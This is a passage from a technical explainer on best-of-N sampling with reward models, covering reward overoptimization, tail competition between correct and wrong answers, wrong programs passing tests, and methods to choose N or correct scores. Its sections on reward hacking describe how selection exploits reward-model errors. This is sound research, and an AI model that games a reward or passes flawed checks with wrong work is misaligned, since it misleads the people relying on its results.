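More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons were no better than one pass, but a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons was much better. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the effect of data.

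The generator's size had little effect on the point at which further selection made answers worse. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same, so the larger generator's answers did not benefit more from the reward model's errors.

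They suspect that the score falls because selection finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, a failure they call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and selection then favours some that are too long. On this view, the β term mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar answers, and its decrease as reward models get larger means that larger ones are more robust.

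### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning against the same reward models. The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak and to pass it. Best-of-N always stays fairly close to the generator, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the model that the last step produced. The KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the same KL divergence, best-of-N can therefore be past its peak while reinforcement learning is still improving. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods are optimizing.

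The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the score of the reward model doing the selecting. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the reward-model score to match best-of-N's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. In their setup, a penalty on KL divergence let training reach a higher reward-model score at a given divergence, but with no measurable improvement in the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping the training sooner. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

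### What later experiments added

The models in these experiments are now old and small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar study with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any value of N.

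This peak rose almost linearly with √(log M), which provides the law for data that the 2022 study lacked. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992), while curves based on √M or M fitted far worse. The exact form is therefore less certain than the finding that more data raises the peak very slowly. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

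Their theory treats each answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A comparison then gives information only about the two answers in it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if a fraction p of all answers suit a given prompt, about 2pM of those are available. No selector can expect to do better than the largest of that many normal draws, so

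gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence. The part with K is the limit that Mroueh proved for any method. The part with M means that once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the generator cannot raise this limit. In this theory, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the data, so the equivalent of 1,000 comparisons would have to become a trillion. Real reward models learn patterns that carry over to answers nobody compared, which the theory ignores, so the experiments are better evidence for the law than the proof is. The bound also describes a ceiling, not a fall.

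Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a threshold if all one knows about a reward model is its average squared error on the generator's answers. Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, so the average squared error on the winners can be up to N times as large. A typical error of 0.1 points on ordinary answers can therefore become 0.8 points on the best of 64. In their tests on GSM8K with a public reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew for several generators, while a more pessimistic selection rule avoided the fall.

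*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trains generators using reward models that produce their judgments as text, also found that larger reward models gave better results, even when they were bigger than the generator. But accuracy on familiar data alone didn't predict which reward model would train a generator best. Reward models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed tests but usually did worse once generators were trained against them. These results concern training, so they are only indirect evidence about best-of-N.

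### The best right answer against the best wrong one

For questions with right and wrong answers, the fall has a simpler explanation. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer in the sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out what this implies as N grows.

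Going from one sample to two, what matters is how a typical correct answer compares with a typical wrong one. Let p be the chance that one answer is correct and q the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, best-of-N succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and outscores the other:

accuracy with two samples = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is p(1 − p)(2q − 1) more than the accuracy of a single sample, so the second sample helps if q is above one half. If scores are normally distributed, q is above one half when the correct answers have the higher average score.

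In a large sample, the spread of the scores matters more. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The square root keeps growing, so a wider spread eventually outweighs any difference in the means. This gives four patterns:

| | Correct answers' scores are more spread out | Wrong answers' scores are more spread out |
|---|---|---|
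| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

If the spreads are equal, the chosen answer will almost always come from the distribution with the higher mean once N is large enough. If the two distributions are identical, the score contains no information about correctness and accuracy stays at p.

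The pattern in the upper right is the most important for users, because small samples make the method look reliable. The turning point is roughly where the best correct and best wrong scores are equal. Writing μc and σc for correct answers and μw and σw for wrong ones, and ignoring the difference between the numbers of correct and wrong answers, the condition is

μc + σc√(2 log N) = μw + σw√(2 log N)

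Solving for N gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

This number is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 23 if that difference is 0.4 and about 268,000 if it is 0.2. The same kind of error can therefore make best-of-64 choose a bad answer on one problem and have no detectable effect on another.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct. Correct answers have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Numerical integration gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

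| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 61% | 66% | 67% | 66% | 59% | 38% |

Past some point, answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct. An answer with a score of 2 is correct 70% of the time, compared with 48% for a score of 4 and 22% for a score of 5. As N grows, the chosen answer's score rises into the range where most answers are wrong. Accuracy peaks near N = 8 here, although n* is 23, because n* marks where the two best scores are roughly level.

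Even when more samples eventually lead to a correct choice, an imperfect score slows the improvement. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure on a problem falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, it falls only about as fast as a power of N. If the standard deviation of correct answers' scores is 1.2 times that of wrong answers' scores, the chance of failure falls as N^−0.44, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

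### How often this happens with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the account on data from Brown and colleagues, who had published 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-N by drawing repeatedly from each pair's answers. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as N grows.

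More samples can make the chosen answer worse, but that doesn't mean best-of-N usually fails at practical sample sizes. With one eight-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. On the subset that Yano and colleagues label as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. With three other reward models, average accuracy also rose while accuracy on the subset fell. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would miss the problems on which extra samples lower accuracy.

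One reason for the mismatch is that the turning point can come at a very large number of samples. Putting this reward model's average means and variances into the formula gives an n* of about 125 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on GSM8K and about 25,000 for its answers on MATH. These figures are rough because n* varies by problem and small changes in the variances change it a lot.

The normal distribution also fits many real scores poorly. Yano and colleagues checked how well various distributions fitted the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to individual MATH problems. With the smallest Skywork reward model, the normal distribution passed a standard test of fit for 45% of the sets of correct answers and only 23% of the sets of wrong ones. The basic argument about the best right and best wrong answers doesn't depend on the normal distribution, but n* does, so n* is more useful as a warning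 sign or a rough guide to when to stop sampling than as a prediction of the best N.

### Rare, extreme errors

In the example with two kinds of answer, the errors depend on whether an answer is correct, because wrong answers get more variable scores. Independent errors can also make the chosen answer worse if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors that are independent of true reward and have much heavier tails than it does. They prove that as the score threshold rises, the average true reward of answers above it returns to the generator's average, so very strong selection does no better than picking one answer at random.

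Suppose an answer's score is its true reward plus an error. The true reward is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds z with probability 1/z³ for any z above 1. The error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws, while the true reward essentially never does, so nearly every answer that scores above 10 does so because of a large error. These answers have an average true reward of about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03.

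Kwa and colleagues show that the average true reward instead grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error is independent of true reward, the error's tails fall faster than any exponential, and true reward has no upper limit. This extends the result for normal noise.

One study tested two openly available reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. The study also used an optimization method to search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about two points above the average for the chat model's texts, and its probability under that model was about e^(−1,340). Best-of-N will almost never select such a sequence, because it chooses only from what the generator writes. This is an advantage over methods that can search all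 possible text.

If the errors have light tails, the fall Gao and colleagues found must have come from errors that depend on quality, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues favour. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but one of their examples shows how errors that depend on quality could cause the fall. In the example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Mediocre answers, with a true reward between −1 and 1, get a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get the correct score. The score is therefore right on average at every level of quality.

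Selection still goes wrong because only mediocre answers can score above their true reward. The average true reward is 0.74 for answers that score above 1, but only 0.32 for those that score above 4, more than 99% of which are mediocre answers with a large error. For extremely high scores, the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because answers at the top of the mediocre range need slightly less error than the rest to reach those scores. The average therefore falls and later recovers part of the way. Even an unbiased reward model with no heavy tails can produce a worse answer from a larger sample.

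### When wrong programs pass the tests

When a check only accepts or rejects answers, accuracy levels off instead of falling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), a model writes programs for HumanEval problems until one passes the original tests. The researchers then run a much larger set of tests to check whether the program is correct. In one failure, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

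When a check accepts some wrong answers, accuracy levels off below 100% as the number of samples grows. Stroebl and colleagues found that the ceiling was lower for weaker models, and that some of these models could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts of their own.

This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the same tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by the much weaker Vicuna-7B, because the two results concern different proportions. If the weak model is right 20% of the time and the strong one 90%, wrong programs that pass make up 1.2% of the weak model's attempts and 3.1% of the strong model's. As a share of all passing programs, however, they are 5.7% for the weak model and 3.3% for the strong one, because the weak model makes many more mistakes, even though the tests catch a larger share of them.

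Even when accuracy levels off, the harm from wrong answers can keep growing. When a program fails its tests, the user knows that the problem remains unsolved, but a wrong program that passes may go into use. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that passed, and zero when there was no result. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even if computation was free.

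They explain this by the mix of problems. Models solve the easy ones in the first few attempts, and on the problems that remain, a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. Suppose 70% of problems are easy and the first attempt always solves them. On the rest, each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing. With a penalty of 4, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Problems solved | Average value |
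|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 72.4% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 76.0% | −0.19 |

Each increase in the limit solves more problems, but the average value falls below zero. In general, if the penalty is c, another attempt is worth making only when more than c/(1 + c) of passing programs are correct. With a penalty of 4, that threshold is 80%, but only 20% of passing programs are correct on the hard problems here.

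## Ways to choose N and limit reward-model errors

The chosen answer's score rises with N on average even when the answers are getting worse, so a developer can't use the score to decide when to stop increasing N. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested this on GSM8K with two public reward models of similar size, an OASST model (1.4 billion parameters) and a Skywork model (1.7 billion). With the OASST model, the chosen answer's score kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to best-of-256.

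| Generator | OASST reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the OASST model, a smaller N would have gained at least 4.8 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama, while Qwen did best with a single answer. None of the rules that Schweisthal and colleagues tried for choosing N brought the OASST results close to the Skywork results. A developer with a weak reward model should therefore look for a better one before tuning N.

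### Estimating the best N from existing feedback

A company may have user feedback on thousands of single answers from its language model but none on best-of-N answers. Schweisthal and colleagues use this feedback to estimate how well best-of-N would have done. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by N·u^(N−1), so they give each labeled answer that weight. To find the percentile, they draw more answers to the same prompt and score them, which requires no further labels. For N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 34, while one at the median gets a weight of almost zero.

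Few labeled answers lie near the top, so the estimate becomes noisy as N grows. With n labeled prompts, the weighted average is about as precise as one from 2n/N equally weighted labels. The GSM8K test started with 3,973 labeled prompts, but at N = 256 its estimate was only about as precise as one from 25 equally weighted labels.

To reduce the noise, the method adds a second model that predicts the true reward:

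estimate = average of [ predicted reward of the winner + weight × (true reward − predicted reward) ]

The second term corrects the predictions where labels show them to be wrong, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. At N = 256, using the weights alone gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as using both. Using the predictions alone gave narrow intervals, but from N = 4 upwards they never contained the true accuracy.

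The simplest rule is to pick the N with the highest estimate. A more careful rule, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's gain over a single answer. It picks the N with the highest bound, or a single answer if no bound is above zero. With enough data, it has at most a 5% chance of choosing an N that is worse than a single answer.

For Qwen with the OASST model, picking the highest estimate led to a harmful N in 73% of trials, compared with 14% for Safe Improvement. The 14% rate is still well above 5% because the intervals were too narrow at large N. At N = 256, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time. When the reward model was good, Safe Improvement gained almost as much as picking the highest estimate. For Llama with the Skywork model, the average gains were 14.1 points with Safe Improvement and 15.1 with the highest estimate.

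HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues proposed in 2025, also tunes N against true rewards. It needs a true reward for every sampled candidate and, as Schweisthal and colleagues point out, doesn't estimate how uncertain its choice of N is.

### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues offer a stopping rule that uses only the scores. As the model generates answers to a prompt, a program fits two normal curves to their scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the distribution of correct answers' scores. If the curve with the lower mean is more spread out, the program calculates n*, the sample size at which the highest-scoring wrong answer is expected to score as high as the highest-scoring correct one. Sampling stops after n* answers, but never before 32.

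Suppose that after 100 answers the higher curve has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the lower one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Then n* is exp(1.5² / (2 × 0.5²)), or 90, and the program stops. If the lower curve's standard deviation were 1.1, n* would be far above the limit on samples and the program would keep sampling.

The table shows results for two eight-billion-parameter reward models, with a limit of 8,192 answers. The "declining" problems are those the researchers label as reward hacking.

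| | Skywork | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, no early stopping | 39.5% | 34.3% |
| All problems, early stopping | 39.4% | 35.0% |
| Declining problems, N = 32 | 15.7% | 19.0% |
| Declining problems, no early stopping | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Declining problems, early stopping | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Answers saved | 28% | 32% |

On problems where accuracy fell after N = 32, the rule recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy. Its main benefit is therefore that it saves computation with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

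The assumption about the two curves was wrong in 11% of cases, where wrong answers had the higher average score. This was usually harmless because the wrong answers' scores were also more spread out, so the rule didn't stop sampling. In 1.4% of all cases, the rule could have stopped on a problem where a larger sample would eventually have helped. The two fitted curves may also separate answers by something other than correctness, such as length.

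### Stopping when another sample is not worth its cost

Some methods stop sampling when the expected improvement in score no longer justifies generating another answer. Kalayci and colleagues (2025) treat this as a Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize found. If the distribution of prizes is known, the best strategy is to stop once a prize exceeds a fixed threshold.

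The threshold is easy to work out if the value of an answer is its percentile among the generator's answers. Let u be the best percentile so far. A new answer beats it with probability 1 − u, and when it does, it is better by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2. If each answer costs c, the program should stop when

u > 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.0001, the threshold is the 98.6th percentile. Reaching it takes 71 draws on average, and the selected response is at the 99.3rd percentile on average. Best-of-N with a fixed sample would need N = 140 to do as well, so stopping once a draw reaches the threshold saves about half the draws.

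Drawing answers one at a time is slow. Jacobson and colleagues therefore draw at most two batches and decide after the first whether a second is worthwhile. If the first batch's best answer is at percentile u, a second batch of N answers raises the best percentile on average by

N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1)

Suppose a second batch of 20 answers carries a total penalty of 0.01. If u is 0.90, the expected gain is 0.058 and the batch is worth drawing. If u is 0.97, the expected gain is only 0.0075 and the program should stop.

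In practice, u has to be estimated from the first batch's scores, which loses much of the benefit. Jacobson and colleagues simulated the method with four generators, three reward models and two sets of prompts. To match best-of-40, it needed 25% fewer answers with known percentiles and 10% fewer with estimated ones, compared with 49% fewer for ideal one-at-a-time stopping. When the method also weighs waiting time, it is less likely to draw a second batch after a slow first one, because the second is likely to be slow too. The combined savings in answers and time then ranged from nothing to 28%, depending on the weight given to waiting time and how strongly batch size affected that time.

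The simulations don't show whether these savings hold for true reward, because they measured success by the reward model's own ranking. If the reward model badly overrates an answer, that answer gets a high percentile and the program stops. A percentile also compares an answer only with others to the same prompt, so on a problem the language model can't solve, even an answer at the 99th percentile is wrong. When Yano and colleagues measured accuracy instead, their rule matched or beat five versions of the rule from Kalayci and colleagues at the same average number of samples, especially when that number was large.

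### Choosing less aggressively

A developer can also keep N fixed and rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n does this by choosing an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. However, an answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin is still usually chosen.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, give each answer a bonus for resembling the rest of the sample:

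total = score + β × average similarity to the sampled answers

A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Suppose one answer scores 2.3 with an average similarity of 0.5, and another scores 2.0 with an average similarity of 0.8. With β = 2, the totals are 2.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.3 and 2.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so the method selects the second, more typical answer.

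They also tried a penalty based on KL divergence, as in reinforcement learning, but it seldom helped. A text's probability depends on its exact wording, so two sentences that differ only in a contraction count as entirely different answers. Measures of similarity in meaning are less affected by such details.

If similarity were 1 for matching answers and 0 for others, the bonus would be proportional to an answer's share of the vote. The method therefore resembles score-weighted voting, but it also works for essays. It should share voting's weakness, because a correct answer that few other samples resemble gets a small bonus.

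With a Mistral model and up to 128 answers per prompt, the method beat ordinary best-of-N in most settings, as scored by a stronger reward model. The reward models that selected the answers were weak, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the stronger model, so the method may help less with a good reward model. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models. About ten prompts scored by the stronger model were enough to find a good value, but human judgments would be noisier. The method also has to compare every pair of answers, which means 8,128 pairs for N = 128.

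Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to each prompt. They start from two existing rules. Soft best-of-n gives an answer with score r a weight of exp(r/λ), while a more pessimistic rule from Huang and colleagues uses weights that rise only linearly with the score. Best-of-Tails covers the range between them with the weight

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/λ), and at α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ. Suppose a sample contains two answers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1. The program picks the first answer 95% of the time with the exponential rule, 65% at α = 1.5, and 59% with the linear rule.

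To set α, the program measures how closely the top scores crowd towards the maximum of 1. Let r₁ be the highest score, r₂ the second highest, and so on. The measure is the average, over the top K answers, of

log[ (1 − r_{K+1}) / (1 − rᵢ) ]

With 16 answers, K is 4, and κ is the average of ln((1 − s₅)/(1 − s)) over the top four scores s, where s₅ is the fifth-highest score. If the top five scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, κ is 0.81. If they are 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.50, κ is 0.15. The program sets α to 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where the developer chooses κ₀. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.89 for the first set of scores and 1.60 for the second.

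Hsu and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for the crowded case, not for the rare, extreme errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Their analysis favours the linear rule in the crowded case because that rule limits how far selection can move from the generator's usual answers. When high scores are rare, their analysis favours the exponential rule because a gentler rule would seldom pick the high-scoring answers.

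In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with N up to 1,024, ordinary and soft best-of-N typically improved and then got worse as N grew. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and didn't decline either. The measure of crowding is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers. A more basic problem is that the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether the high-scoring answers are good. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving even with heavy-tailed scores, as long as most of the top-scoring answers are correct.

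### Correcting the scores

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that the models don't share. In the earlier example, where true reward and error each have a variance of 1, best-of-64 with one reward model raises true reward by 1.66. With four reward models whose errors are independent, the gain is 2.10. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 1.84, and even an unlimited number of such models would only raise it to 1.91.

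But models often share errors, as the judges of MATH solutions did in Iyengar's data. In a 2023 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the generator. The predictor tends to make larger errors on answers unlike its training data, so the size of its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

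corrected score = score − λ × (predictor's error)²

Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Calculating the penalty takes roughly as much computation as scoring the answer.

The idea reverses a method from reinforcement learning that rewards a program for exploring states its predictor gets wrong. In that method, the predictor often learns to imitate a network with random weights, but imitating the reward model's own representation worked much better here. With λ = 0.8 and N = 512, it gave 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 74.9% for a random network. Larger predictors did slightly worse than small ones, apparently because they learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers too.

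The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and an OASST reward model, with the predictor trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Corrected score, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

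On GSM8K, the corrected score at N = 512 beat the reward model at its best N. On the other two tests it didn't, so choosing N well would have helped more than the correction. The best method on those two tests was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most familiar answer. At large N, using the reward model there gave worse results than leaving it out, and no label-free measurement would have shown that it should be dropped.

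Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong one that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The reward model's decline on GSM8K was also unusually steep. In tests by Schweisthal and colleagues, the same generator with an OASST reward model lost only half a point between a single answer and best-of-256. Differences in prompts or answer formats may explain the gap, and they would also affect how much any correction can help.

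### Whether best-of-N is optimal

Huang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that best-of-N is suboptimal and proposed the linear rule instead. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, concluded that best-of-N is essentially optimal if N is well chosen. The two results rest on different assumptions. Block is an author of both papers.

Both papers measure a selection method against a comparison policy, which can be any distribution over answers that one wants to match. Regret is how far the method falls short of that policy. The number of samples needed depends on how often the generator writes the answers the comparison policy would give. Theorists call this coverage, though it is not the same as pass@N. For example, if the comparison policy always gives an answer that the generator writes once in 100 attempts, no method can reliably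 match it with ten samples.

Huang and colleagues measure regret in average true reward and assume a limit on the reward model's average squared error. Under these assumptions, best-of-N can do worse than the linear rule even with the best N. Sriraman and Block measure regret by how often an answer beats a single draw from the generator. They describe the reward model by ε, the fraction of pairs of the generator's answers that it puts in the wrong order, with ties counting as half. Apart from a constant factor, the regret of best-of-N is then at most

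N·ε·log(1/ε) + S(N/log(1/ε))

S(M) is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the generator's. If the comparison policy always writes an answer that the generator writes once in 100 attempts, S(50) is 50% and S(100) is zero. The first term grows with N because stronger selection finds more of the reward model's mistakes. The second shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain what the comparison policy would write. In the worst case, provably no method that uses only samples and scores can beat the best compromise between the two terms by more than a logarithmic factor.

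Both conclusions can be true. Suppose 99% of a generator's answers are worth between 1 and 2 points and the other 1% are worth 100. A method that always returns the best of the ordinary answers beats a single draw about 99% of the time. One that always returns a 100-point answer wins 99.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The win rates are almost equal, but the first method's answers are worth about 2 points each and the second's are worth 100. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare answers of this kind, which hardly affect the win rate.

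The measures of reward-model error also differ. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues also found best-of-N optimal here if N is well chosen. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the linear rule or needed fewer samples.

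The more favourable result is still a weak guarantee. Ignoring the constant factor, the first term exceeds 1 at N = 5 if a reward model misorders 10% of pairs. The bound is then uninformative, because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. "Optimal" here means only that no other method has a much better worst case, so an optimal method can still perform badly. Win rate is also the wrong measure when rare answers can do serious harm, because a method that is slightly better 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time has an excellent win rate.

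To stop large samples from making answers worse, Sriraman and Block suggest picking at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the sample. With 1,000 answers and M = 50, the program picks one of the top 20. Its regret is at most a constant times

S(M) + M·ε + 1/N

With M fixed, increasing N now only lowers this limit. But M now controls the compromise that N used to control, so a developer still has to tune M. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when this protection isn't needed.

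### What a developer can learn without true labels

Without true labels, a developer can measure how fast the winning score rises, how much the sampled answers agree, and how much the winners differ from the reward model's training data. These measurements are enough to estimate how much another batch is likely to raise the winning score. But scores alone can't show whether the reward model's top 1% of answers are all correct or all wrong, and therefore whether best-of-N with a large sample would be excellent or useless. Label-free methods have to rely on an assumption, such as that correct answers score higher on average, and checking it requires labels.

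If a developer can pay for labels, labeling best-of-N winners is much more efficient than labeling ordinary answers. For N = 64, labels on 400 ordinary answers are equivalent, after weighting, to only about 12 labels on winners. Comparing several values of N requires fewer than one label per value for each prompt, because the same answer can win at more than one N. For example, if the first 4, the first 16 and all 64 answers come from one sample, the comparison needs an average of 2.5 labels per prompt instead of three.

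Small losses remain hard to detect. Suppose that on 20% of prompts, either best-of-4 or best-of-64 is right and the other is wrong. With 400 labeled prompts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points, so only a difference above about four points would be clear. Detecting a 1.5-point loss, like Qwen's with the OASST model, would take roughly 3,600 prompts.

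## Best-of-N compared with tree search

Best-of-N uses the reward model only on finished answers. Tree search also scores partial answers and spends more computation on the prefixes that score well. The ten-step example showed that this can save an exponential amount of work if the scores are accurate. With real reward models, the saving depends on how well early scores predict the final result and how much computation the extra scoring takes.

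| Method | When it scores | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Once, when the answer is complete | The answer loses the final comparison |
| Speculative rejection | Whenever memory fills up | The answer stops for good |
| Beam search | After every step | The prefix drops out for good |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | After every step | The prefix is less likely to survive |
| Monte Carlo tree search | At new branches or at the end of trial completions | Later trials go there less often |

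### How the search methods work

Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, called the beam. The generator writes several possible next steps for each prefix, a process reward model scores the results, and the program keeps the best. With a beam of four and six continuations of each prefix, the reward model scores 24 candidates and the program keeps four. The program repeats this until the answers are complete. Beam search never returns to a discarded prefix, so one low score at an early step can remove the only correct solution.

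Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a possible next step, and the program repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting from the prompt, follow existing branches to a prefix that has none.
2. Expansion: have the generator write several possible next steps from that prefix.
3. Rollout: have the generator finish the answer from a new step, and score the result.
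4. Backpropagation: update the average score and the number of visits for every prefix along the path.

During selection, the program has to balance branches that have scored well against branches it has hardly tried. A standard rule picks the branch with the highest value of

average score + c · √(log n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of visits to the current prefix, nᵢ is the number of visits to branch i, and c is a constant that controls exploration. Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has visited a prefix 20 times. It took one branch 16 times, with an average score of 0.6, and another four times, with an average of 0.5. The totals are 0.82 and 0.93, so it tries the second branch next.

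Some versions of tree search skip the rollout and use a trained network to estimate the value of each new partial answer, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does for board positions. Versions with rollouts need scores only for complete answers, but they have to generate far more text.

Sequential Monte Carlo extends N prefixes together. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyze a version that gives each prefix a weight after every step:

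weight = score of the new prefix / score of the old prefix

The program then draws N prefixes at random in proportion to these weights. It may copy a promising prefix several times and drop a weak one. Dividing by the old score avoids counting it twice, since it already affected the previous draw.

Suppose four prefixes each scored 0.5 and now score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing the new scores by the old gives weights of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so each draw picks the first prefix 40% of the time and the last 10% of the time. Over four draws, the last prefix has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of never being picked, and even the first has a 13% chance.

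The randomness in sequential Monte Carlo is meant to produce a fair sample of the generator's correct answers, whereas beam search looks for the highest scores. For a mathematics problem, a program using sequential Monte Carlo can still return the highest-scoring of its N completed answers, as best-of-N does.

### Stopping weak answers early

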